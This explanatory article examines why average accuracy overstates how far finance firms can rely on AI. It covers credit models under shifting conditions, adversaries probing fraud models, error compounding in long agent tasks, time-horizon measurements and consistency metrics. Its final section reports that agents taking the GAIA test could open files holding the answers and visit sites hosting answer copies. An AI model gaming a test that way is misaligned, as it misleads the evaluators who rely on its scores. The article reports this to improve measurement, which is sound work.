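# Reliability under changing conditions and under attack as a limit on trust in AI, with finance as the main case

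## What it means to rely on an AI system in finance

Banks, lenders, insurers and investment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate who will repay a loan, detect fraudulent payments, forecast prices and, more recently, read documents and carry out office tasks. Most of these systems learn statistical patterns from past records and apply them to new cases. Developers usually report a system's quality as an average, such as the share of test cases it gets right. That average is not enough to establish whether a firm can safely act on the output, because errors can compound over a long task, conditions can change from those in the records, and people can search for mistakes to profit from. Finance is a useful case for studying these problems because its conditions change often and someone usually profits from a wrong decision.

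### A lender's model that ranked well and missed its targets

The American company Upstart, founded in 2012, runs an online marketplace where banks and credit unions use its machine-learning models to make loans. In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, its chief executive, Girouard (2022), compared default rates on almost two million loans made between 2018 and 2021. Defaults rose steadily from the model's safest grade to its riskiest among borrowers with similar FICO scores (the standard American credit score), while FICO scores made little further difference within a grade. Girouard put the model's power to separate low-risk from high-risk borrowers at five times FICO's. Research on a large online lending platform offers similar evidence, though one of the three researchers came from Upstart. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) estimated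 that a traditional model would have made applicants 60% more likely to be rejected.

But Girouard was writing to explain a bad quarter. Of the quarterly batches of loans sold to institutional investors, Upstart expected 12 to beat their target return and five to fall short. Government stimulus in 2020 had pushed defaults down on most types of loan, and its end in late 2021 pushed them up again. The model still ranked borrowers in roughly the right order, but default rates had shifted at every level of risk. Upstart still forecast a profit on every batch, and an investor who had bought equal amounts of each could expect 9.8% a year against a target of about 8%. Some lenders and investors nevertheless paused or cut their lending, and Upstart told shareholders to expect revenue to drop by a quarter in three months. In March of that year, an analyst quoted by S&P Global had warned that the model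 was not yet "battle-tested", since the company had never operated through a true recession.

Upstart now publishes an index of how far the economy is raising or lowering defaults on its loans, with 1.0 representing normal conditions. Upstart (2026) put the index at 1.49 in July 2026, or 49% more default risk than in a normal economy. The index has stayed above 1.0 since February 2022, so the baseline may no longer represent normal conditions.

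Upstart recalibrates its models to the latest reading, which has caused errors in the other direction. In the summer of 2025, its model tightened lending in response to risk signals that soon receded, and the share of applicants who got a loan fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in a quarter, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). Girouard agreed that the model had been "overreacting" but preferred that to one that reacts too little.

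### Capability, reliability and trust

Capability is what a system can do at all, and the usual measure of it is the average success rate on a set of tasks. Upstart's tables of default rates are good evidence of capability. Reliability is how dependably a system performs: whether it behaves the same way each time and under varied conditions, and whether its failures are foreseeable and limited in harm. (Researchers have split the idea into as many as twelve separate measures.)

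Engineers often define reliability more narrowly. *Update Opacity* (2026), drawing on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as continued correct operation over time "under expected conditions". Hardly anyone in 2019 expected a pandemic stimulus, so a lender's model could meet this definition and still disappoint whoever bought the loans. Much of what a firm with money at stake needs to know is how a model will perform under unexpected conditions.

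*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) formally distinguishes capability from reliability for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searching, calling software or making payments. An agent is capable of a task if some run of it reaches the goal, and reliably capable if some run reaches the goal using only actions the rules allow. A run that gives a correct answer after the agent reads a customer file it had no right to open meets the first definition but not the second. Even the second definition requires only one successful run, whereas a bank that processes a thousand mortgage files wants to know how many of the thousand runs will reach the goal without breaking the rules.

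Trust is harder to define because different fields use the word differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that researchers who study how people work with AI advice tend to treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, meaning whether people accept or reject advice in each case. Someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. Many philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more, and *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) adds that trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person. Relying on a loan model requires none of this, and *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) offers a simpler definition of trust as a decision to rely on a system, and of trustworthiness as the properties that justify that decision. People can therefore trust an untrustworthy system or refuse to rely on a trustworthy one.

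In finance, trust in an AI system is justified reliance, which means handing over a decision without checking each result and having evidence that this is reasonable. A loan officer who rechecks every score has not handed over the decision. The score may still help, but the officer's own work keeps the errors out, and the firm still pays for that work.

The evidence needed to trust an AI system depends on the consequences of its failures. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) proposes considering how severe an agent's failures are, how easily people can detect them and how easily systems can recover. The proposal concerns programming, but it also applies well to finance. Two models with the same error rate can deserve quite different amounts of trust if one model's mistakes are discovered within an hour and the other's after two years.

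### Four uses, and who pays for a mistake

A credit-scoring model uses what a lender knows about an applicant to estimate the probability of default, which sets the interest rate or leads to a refusal. Upstart's *Form 10-K* for 2024 lists credit history, employment, education and bank transactions among more than 2,500 variables, and the company had trained its personal-loan model on nearly 82 million repayment events. If the model misses a default, whoever holds the loan loses money. In 2024, institutional investors bought 65% of the loans made through Upstart by value, lending partners kept 25% and Upstart held 10%, so most of the direct risk lay with firms that had not built the model.

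When an AI system approves a borrower who later defaults, the lender finds out slowly. Defaults come three to five months after the first missed payment, according to Upstart (2026), and the first missed payment may come long after the loan. The lender may never find out about the opposite mistake, refusing a good borrower, because nobody can see whether that person would have repaid.

**Fraud detection.** The model takes in details of a payment or an application, such as the amount, recipient, device, account history and perhaps a photograph of an identity card. It produces a score, which software uses to let the payment through, block it or send it to a person for review. If the model wrongly blocks a payment, the customer at the till notices within seconds. If it misses a theft, the loss falls on the customer, the bank or the merchant, depending on the rules for that kind of payment, and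 the bank may find out only when the account holder reads a statement and complains. Missed money laundering is even harder to discover, because often no victim is watching the account.

A trading model takes in prices, company accounts and news, and produces a forecast or an order to buy or sell. The firm and its clients bear the losses. They can see a loss almost at once, but it can take a long time to tell whether the model has stopped working or has just been unlucky. Firms rely heavily on backtests, which test a strategy on past data. Etchepare, in *Taking AI Out of the Vacuum*, a discussion from the University of Chicago's business school, points out that a pattern in prices can fade once enough traders act on it, so a model with a good backtest may "fail quietly". That risk may be one reason large firms are cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide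 trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* article summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*.

**Language-model agents** are built on the kind of model that powers chatbots. They take an instruction and any documents the task needs, such as emails, invoices, payslips or web pages. They produce text and also take actions, such as completing a form, changing a record or making a payment. The Canadian bank TD has announced an agent system for parts of its mortgage and home-equity lending that cuts some work from hours to minutes, according to *AI in Finance*, an account of a meeting that the Quebec research institute Mila held with financial firms and regulators. The bank or its customer pays for a mistake, and how long it takes to discover one varies widely. A payment to the wrong account may be irreversible by the time anyone reads the log, while a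 misread payslip can go unnoticed until the borrower falls behind. Mila also reports that most organisations still lack reliable ways to evaluate such systems in realistic financial settings. Testers have to judge whole sequences of actions, and a great many sequences are possible.

### How much firms have handed over

The most recent official count of AI use in British finance is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 86% of the 196 firms that responded were using AI. Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about agents, 80% had some in place. Only 2% had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement, and no more than 9% used agents, or planned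 to within the following year, for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments.

Such figures depend heavily on which firms respond. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 which found that only 21% of firms in finance and property had adopted AI, and notes that larger firms adopt it at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. Internationally, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of surveyed financial firms were adopting AI at some level, with 57% at least piloting it for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk.

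The caution about agents does not extend to older kinds of model. Upstart, for example, completes more than 90% of its loans with no human intervention on its side. A credit model produces one number for one question, and lenders can check that number against years of repayments. Neither is true of agents yet. But a firm that does not monitor an AI system has in effect handed over the decision to it, even if the firm has a policy on AI. Only about half of the firms in the detailed British survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, although 94% had a firm-wide policy or set of principles.

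### How the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. Statisticians sort these shifts by which part of the data has changed. Here, x stands for the inputs (such as a loan application) and y for the outcome (default or repayment).

In the simplest kind of shift, the mix of applications, P(x), changes while the chance of default for a given application, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a lender that starts advertising to students will see more short credit histories. A short history may imply the same chance of repayment as before, but the model has seen few examples and may estimate that chance badly.

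Base rates can change too. In a recession P(y), the overall share of borrowers who default, goes up. If defaulters and repayers each look as they did before, Bayes' rule gives the consequence exactly:

odds of default given x = (how much more common x is among defaulters than among repayers) × (overall odds of default)

The bracketed term involving x has not changed, so every borrower's odds of default rise by the same factor. If the overall odds go up by half, a borrower with a 2% chance of default now has about a 3% chance, and one with a 10% chance has about a 14% chance. The borrowers' risk ranking stays the same, but every stated probability is now too low, which can be enough to turn a lender's profit into a loss. Girouard's account of 2022 fits this pattern fairly well.

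In a concept shift, the same inputs come to imply different outcomes. Suppose a relief programme lets struggling borrowers skip payments without a mark on their record. A clean record is then weaker evidence that a borrower is safe, and a model trained on data from earlier years will rank some risky people as safe. A base-rate change also changes the risk implied by a given application, but it does so by one common factor. A concept shift makes some applicants riskier relative to others, so the ranking becomes wrong and no single correction will fix it.

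A lender can spot a change in the inputs on the day the applications arrive. The other two kinds of change show up only in loan outcomes, which take months. Upstart looks at early missed payments instead of waiting for full defaults, which shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it. The company also acknowledges that it cannot accurately forecast the economy.

### When someone chooses the cases

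A recession may hit borrowers whom a model scores inaccurately, but only by chance, whereas an adversary looks for such errors. An adversary is a person or program that chooses its behaviour to make a model err in its favour, such as an applicant who learns which answers raise a score or a thief who tests what size of payment gets through.

People who attack financial AI seldom need to break into anything. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of such attacks, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that adversaries often work through legitimate channels, by shaping the inputs a model receives in the ordinary course of business. The software still runs as its makers intended during these attacks.

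This undermines average accuracy as a guide, and the reason is visible in how one computes the average. Divide the cases into types. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all cases and the model gets a fraction aᵢ of that type right, then

average accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ

Each a is the model's accuracy on one type of case, and each p is how often that type occurs in the world, which a tester estimates from past data. When the p's change for reasons unrelated to the a's, a type of case that the model handles badly will often stay rare if it was rare before. An adversary, however, chooses the p's and makes the type with the lowest a as common as possible.

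A bank might test a fraud model on 10,000 past attempts and find that it catches 9,900 and misses the 100 that are small transfers to accounts opened that week. The bank reports a catch rate of 99%. A thief who knows nothing about the model and picks attempts at random from the same mix will need about 100 tries, on average, to get one through, and then has no reason to try anything else. Once half of all attempts follow this pattern, the catch rate falls to about 50%. If every thief learns the pattern and uses it, the rate falls to zero, even though the model hasn't changed.

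Real adversaries face limits that this example leaves out. Failed attempts cost money, stolen cards stop working, banks close accounts, and a doctored application still has to look plausible. Zeng and colleagues take these constraints seriously, but they cite experiments in which attacks succeeded under such limits without setting off immediate alarms. Knowing what it costs a thief to find a gap, and how much the thief can then take before the bank notices, would therefore be more useful to the bank in the example than its 99% figure.

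## Why long and costly tasks demand very low error rates

A success rate of 99% can be too low even when nobody is trying to make a system fail. An agent that handles a mortgage application might open dozens of documents, copy figures from them, run calculations and fill in a form. One figure misread near the start can make everything after it wrong. A single failure may also cost far more than the agent saves on a case that goes well.

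### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that nobody repairs an error once the agent has made it. The agent gets through two steps with probability p × p, through three with p × p × p, and so on:

chance of completing the task = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 50-step task only about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete about 95% of such tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would need to get about 99.98% of steps right, or one error in 5,000 steps. When errors are rare, the completion rate depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors per task, which is the number of steps multiplied by the error rate per step. Doubling a task's length therefore lowers the completion rate about as much as doubling the error rate.

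A long task demands a very low error rate only if its later steps depend on earlier ones. A bank that puts 1,000 separate mortgage files through an agent with a 1% failure rate per file can expect about ten bad files and 990 good ones, because a mistake in one file doesn't affect the others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a nonprofit that tests AI models, likewise treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

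### The half-life model

Steps are awkward to count in real work, since one person might describe a job as ten steps and another as a hundred. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring a task's length as the time a person would need for it. The model assumes a constant hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work, given no failure so far, is the same throughout the task. If that rate is λ per minute, the chance of getting through a task of t minutes is

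S(t) = e^(−λt)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so Ord uses the term "half-life" for the task length at which an agent's chance of success falls to 50%. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

To find the longest task an agent can complete with success rate q, set S(t) = q, which gives t = −ln q / λ. Dividing by the half-life removes λ:

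length at success rate q ÷ length at 50% success = ln q ÷ ln 0.5

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% length | Longest task if the half-life is one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds |

Progress shrinks these gaps slowly. When Ord wrote, the task length that leading agents completed half the time was doubling every seven months. At that pace, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would cut the delay to about two years.

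### What METR has measured

Ord's data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR study in which Kwa and colleagues ran agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They compared the agents' success with the time skilled people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which a curve fitted to its success rate falls to 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

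The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the half-life model's prediction of 0.32, given the noise in the data. METR's later estimates for the same model, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at about 55 and 20 minutes, have a ratio of 0.36. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025), while the half-life model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

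Time horizons have since grown far longer, and estimates of them less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because there are too few long tasks. METR (2026) introduced an enlarged suite in January with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five of them. By May, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on the ones that called for judgement. For example, Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful.

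METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. So horizons at the success rates that matter most for payments and lending are extrapolations.

Data from inside companies suggest the extrapolation could be poor. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how its researchers use coding agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. If 46% success at three hours reflected a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about 52 minutes. Ratios that the writer Ramez Naam calculated from OpenAI's data imply only about 12 minutes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in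 AI are Wrong*, takes this as evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do reliably in real work. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate at any task length.

### Where the half-life model fails

If the 80% horizon is shorter than the constant-hazard model predicts, agents fail more of the short tasks, relative to the long ones, than the model implies. The human results in METR's study depart even further from the model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Because 12 hours is eight half-lives, the model predicts 0.4% success at that length, not the 6.25% given in Ord's essay.

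One explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, perhaps because whoever gets through the early stages understands the problem. Ord came round to this view in 2026, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate". *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves cannot establish that the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

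Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Average success is then 55% on one-hour tasks and 38% on two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, success on two-hour tasks would be 55% squared, or 30%. The actual average is higher because most of the successes on two-hour tasks are on easy ones. The hazard therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as GPT-5's is, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

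METR's repeated runs support the idea that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for AI. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rose steadily with length.

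A bank that tests an agent on short tasks and multiplies to estimate its reliability on long ones may also be too optimistic. Zhao gave the small open model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when the task continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 percentage points lower on its first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The task was artificial and both models were small, but the results show that p need not stay fixed as n grows.

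### When delegation pays

The success rate a firm needs also depends on money. Let B be the benefit when an agent completes a task correctly and L the loss when it fails, and assume that nobody checks the result. The average gain per task is pB − (1 − p)L, where p is now the chance of success on the whole task. The gain is positive when

p > L / (B + L)

An agent that pays invoices might save $5 of staff time on each one and lose $2,000 whenever it pays the wrong account. To break even, it has to succeed 99.75% of the time, which means failing no more than once in about 400 payments. If each payment takes 50 dependent steps, the agent can make only one unrepaired error in about 20,000 steps. Under the half-life model, an agent reaches 99.75% on tasks about 1/280 as long as those it completes half the time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon, like Opus 4.6, would reach it on tasks that take a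 person about two and a half minutes.

In *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan judge that autonomous agents in high-stakes settings need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop being a concern. If each success gains $5, an agent breaks even at those two accuracies when each failure loses about $5,000 and $500,000, respectively.

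The formula uses averages, so it suits a firm that makes many small payments and can absorb the losses when some go wrong. A firm needs a stricter standard if one loss could bankrupt it, or if a single fault could make the agent fail on hundreds of payments in one afternoon.

**Checking.** Suppose a person checks each result at a cost of C, catches a share d of the failures and puts each of those right for R. The average cost of a failure falls from L to

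K = dR + (1 − d)L

and delegation pays when

p > (K + C) / (K + B)

If the check on an invoice costs $1 and catches 95% of failures, and each caught failure costs $10 to fix, K is $109.50 and the threshold falls from 99.75% to 96.5%. With a $4 check, the threshold is 99.1%. A $5 check uses up the whole saving, so even a perfect agent would gain the firm nothing. These figures leave out false alarms, which would raise the threshold. The $1 check is worth keeping even for an agent that meets the 99.75% threshold without it. It saves about $1,890 per failure on average, so it pays for itself unless the agent fails less than once in about 1,900 payments.

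**Reversibility** lowers the threshold by reducing L. If the bank can reverse 90% of wrong payments for $20 each and loses $2,000 on each of the others, the average loss is $218. An unchecked agent then needs a success rate of 97.8%, or one failure in about 45 payments. A short delay before money leaves the account may therefore help the bank as much as a much better model would. But the bank has to discover the mistake while it can still reverse the payment, and discovering a misread payslip could take months.

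### Catching and repairing errors

Under the formula pⁿ, any error makes the whole task fail, but people and agents often notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of them before they do harm, only 0.1% of steps have a lasting error, and success on 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. METR's horizons already include these repairs, because METR scores the final result and agents can correct themselves along the way.

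Trying to correct errors can also introduce new ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites evidence that prompting models to reconsider can make them abandon correct answers. If the agent in the example also makes 1% of its correct steps wrong when it reviews them, its final error rate is about 1.1% per step, slightly worse than with no review.

One mistake can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether language models could carry out a long plan they were given. On each turn, a model looked up given words in a dictionary of numbers and added the values to a running total, which required no outside knowledge. Models that were almost perfect on one turn still lost accuracy over many. Sinha and colleagues then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and the models made more errors on later ones, so the assumption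 that steps are independent did not hold. Models that reason at length before answering largely escaped the effect, and the accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning mode stayed fairly stable at turn 100, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* also notes. The finding therefore applies less to current agents, most of which reason this way, than to the models of a few years ago.

### Voting, and why shared errors limit it

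Engineers have long built dependable machines from undependable parts by duplicating the parts. If three copies of a system each err independently with probability e, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two copies err, which has probability

3e² − 2e³

With e at 1%, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of getting all 50 steps right rises from 61% to 98.5%, with three times the computation. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) addresses the harder case in which the parts that count the votes also fail. It shows that repeated majority votes can still keep errors under control throughout a long computation, as long as each part fails independently and rarely enough.

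Meyerson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. Without error correction, even a 50% chance of finishing would require an error rate below one in 1.5 million. For each move, the researchers gave fresh calls to the model the current position and the rule for choosing the next move. They discarded badly formed or overlong replies and kept sampling until one answer led by three votes. If each call is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the wrong answer wins the vote about once in a million moves. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

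The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Every step was tiny, a known rule determined the right move, and correct answers always matched exactly, which made votes easy to count. Some financial tasks, such as copying a figure from a payslip, share these features, but judging whether a borrower's explanation for a gap in employment is believable does not.

Voting also depends on copies making different mistakes. Suppose again that each copy errs on 1% of steps, but a fifth of those errors come from a shared cause, such as an ambiguous form that misleads every copy. All the copies then fail on the same 0.2% of steps, and adding voters cannot push the error rate below that. The chance of getting 50 steps right is therefore at most about 90%, and three voters would already come close to that limit.

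Copies of one model share many of their errors. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. GPT-5 failed every run on a third of the tasks, so a vote among its runs would have failed on those tasks too. A different model, a person or a fixed rule such as a payment limit may add more protection than another ten copies, provided it does not share their blind spot.

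### When ability requires reliability

On a long task with no checks along the way, a low error rate is part of what makes an agent capable. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 dependent steps.

An unreliable system can still be highly capable when its finished results are easy to check. If an agent solves a problem on 1% of independent attempts, 459 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one solution, and the failures waste only computing time. Mathematics and programming benefit from this more than most fields, because software can check many of the results.

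The reliability then has to come from the checker. If it wrongly accepts just 1% of bad answers, about half of the answers it accepts from this agent will be wrong, because bad answers outnumber good ones by 99 to one. A firm can use the approach to track down a discrepancy between two sets of accounts, since a program can confirm whether a proposed correction makes them agree. It cannot do the same with a loan decision, because even after running a credit model 459 times, the lender would have to wait for the borrower to repay or default to check the decision.

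## Whether AI agents behave consistently and know when they will fail

An agent that completes 90% of its tasks may fail the same tenth every time or a different tenth every day. If it always fails on the same kind of task, a bank can learn which cases to leave to its staff. If the failures vary unpredictably, the bank depends on the agent to give some warning. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so testers need other measures to tell them apart.

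In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), all from Princeton University, propose twelve measures of reliability. They drew on engineering standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where four concerns recur: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with altered conditions (robustness), fails in ways people can foresee (predictability) and does limited harm when it fails (safety).

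| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and computing vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when software tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
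| | Environment | The same share when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompt | The same share when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | The gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher confidence score than a failure |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0 |
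| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is measured by the Brier score alone. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

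### How the tests worked

The agents took two existing tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. People answer more than 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the agent works for a simulated airline, where it changes bookings and issues refunds under a written policy. Software then checks whether the airline's database contains what it should.

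Fifteen models took part, released between March 2024 and May 2026:

- from OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (in two settings) and GPT-5.5;
- from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash;
- from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in each model's word choice where they could, but results still varied, partly because rounding errors differ with the load on a provider's servers.

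The researchers then changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. Other software made tools fail or changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for rule violations. The study left out deliberate attacks such as prompt injection.

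### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two similar names describe very different results from repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has probability p of success on a task, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 99.8%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^k) is 41%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test four attempts and keep the best one, but a bank whose agent gets one attempt at each customer's request needs a high pass^k.

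Pass^8 is the chance that an agent succeeds on all eight attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks in a test. It can't be calculated from the overall success rate alone. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, its pass^8 is 50%. If it has an even chance on every task, its pass^8 is 0.4%.

Real agents fall in between. On the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of 44%. An agent with a 69% chance on every task would have had a pass^8 of only 5%, so Opus 5.5 must have been dependable on a large share of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra was much less consistent. It passed 44% of single attempts and had a pass@8 of 76%, but its pass^8 was only 13%.

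The choice of measure can also change which agent looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each business workflow 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of tasks and every time on 18%, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 79% and every time on 48%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for success on a single attempt but second for success on all 20. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent on the 50 computer tasks in *cua-speedrun* (2026), where it solved 42 in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent will be as consistent on one kind of work as on another.

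Average scores can hide inconsistent behavior. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 tasks and found that 24 succeeded at least once, but only 12 succeeded every time. The average scores barely moved because some tasks switched from success to failure and others did the reverse.

Estimating pass^k takes more runs than one might expect. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs, where the estimated pass^8 is 1 in 45, or 2.2%. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. The estimate is right on average over many tasks but very noisy for a single task.

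Some published figures for repeated success may be calculated from the single-attempt average instead of measured in repeated runs. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* quotes 78% for GPT-5.5 Pro on single attempts at tax tasks and 29% for five successes in a row. The 29% may be such a calculation, since it equals 78% to the fifth power. The magazine's figures for a test of banking customer support look more like measurements. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 37% of single attempts and four times in a row on 21% of tasks, while 37% to the fourth power is about 2%.

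### The corrected consistency score

Pass^k rewards success, whereas the outcome-consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues rewards any result that repeats. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeded on a task, the task's score is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall figure is the average over tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04.

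The preprint used a different formula, and four outside readers found a mistake in it. The formula divided the variance of the runs by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. But it used the sample variance, which is meant for estimating the variance of a wider population. For four successes in five runs, the sample variance is 0.20 and p(1 − p) is 0.16, so the score was 1 − 0.20/0.16, or −0.25. The software replaced negative scores with 0. Every mixed result therefore scored 0, and an agent that failed once in five runs got the same score as one that failed twice.

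Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the final results, now gives outcome-consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two tests. These are not comparable with the preprint's range of 30% to 75%. When runs are few, new scores near the bottom of the scale are slightly too high. An agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.20, because one result often outnumbers the other by chance.

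### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

While preparing the final version, the researchers found three ways agents could have cheated on GAIA. The file that held each question also held the answer, and the agent could open the folder it was in. Some folder names revealed which test the agent was taking. Many agents also went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers removed the answers, hid the test's name and blocked the common sites. They also fixed faults that had lowered scores, including a missing piece of software that made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

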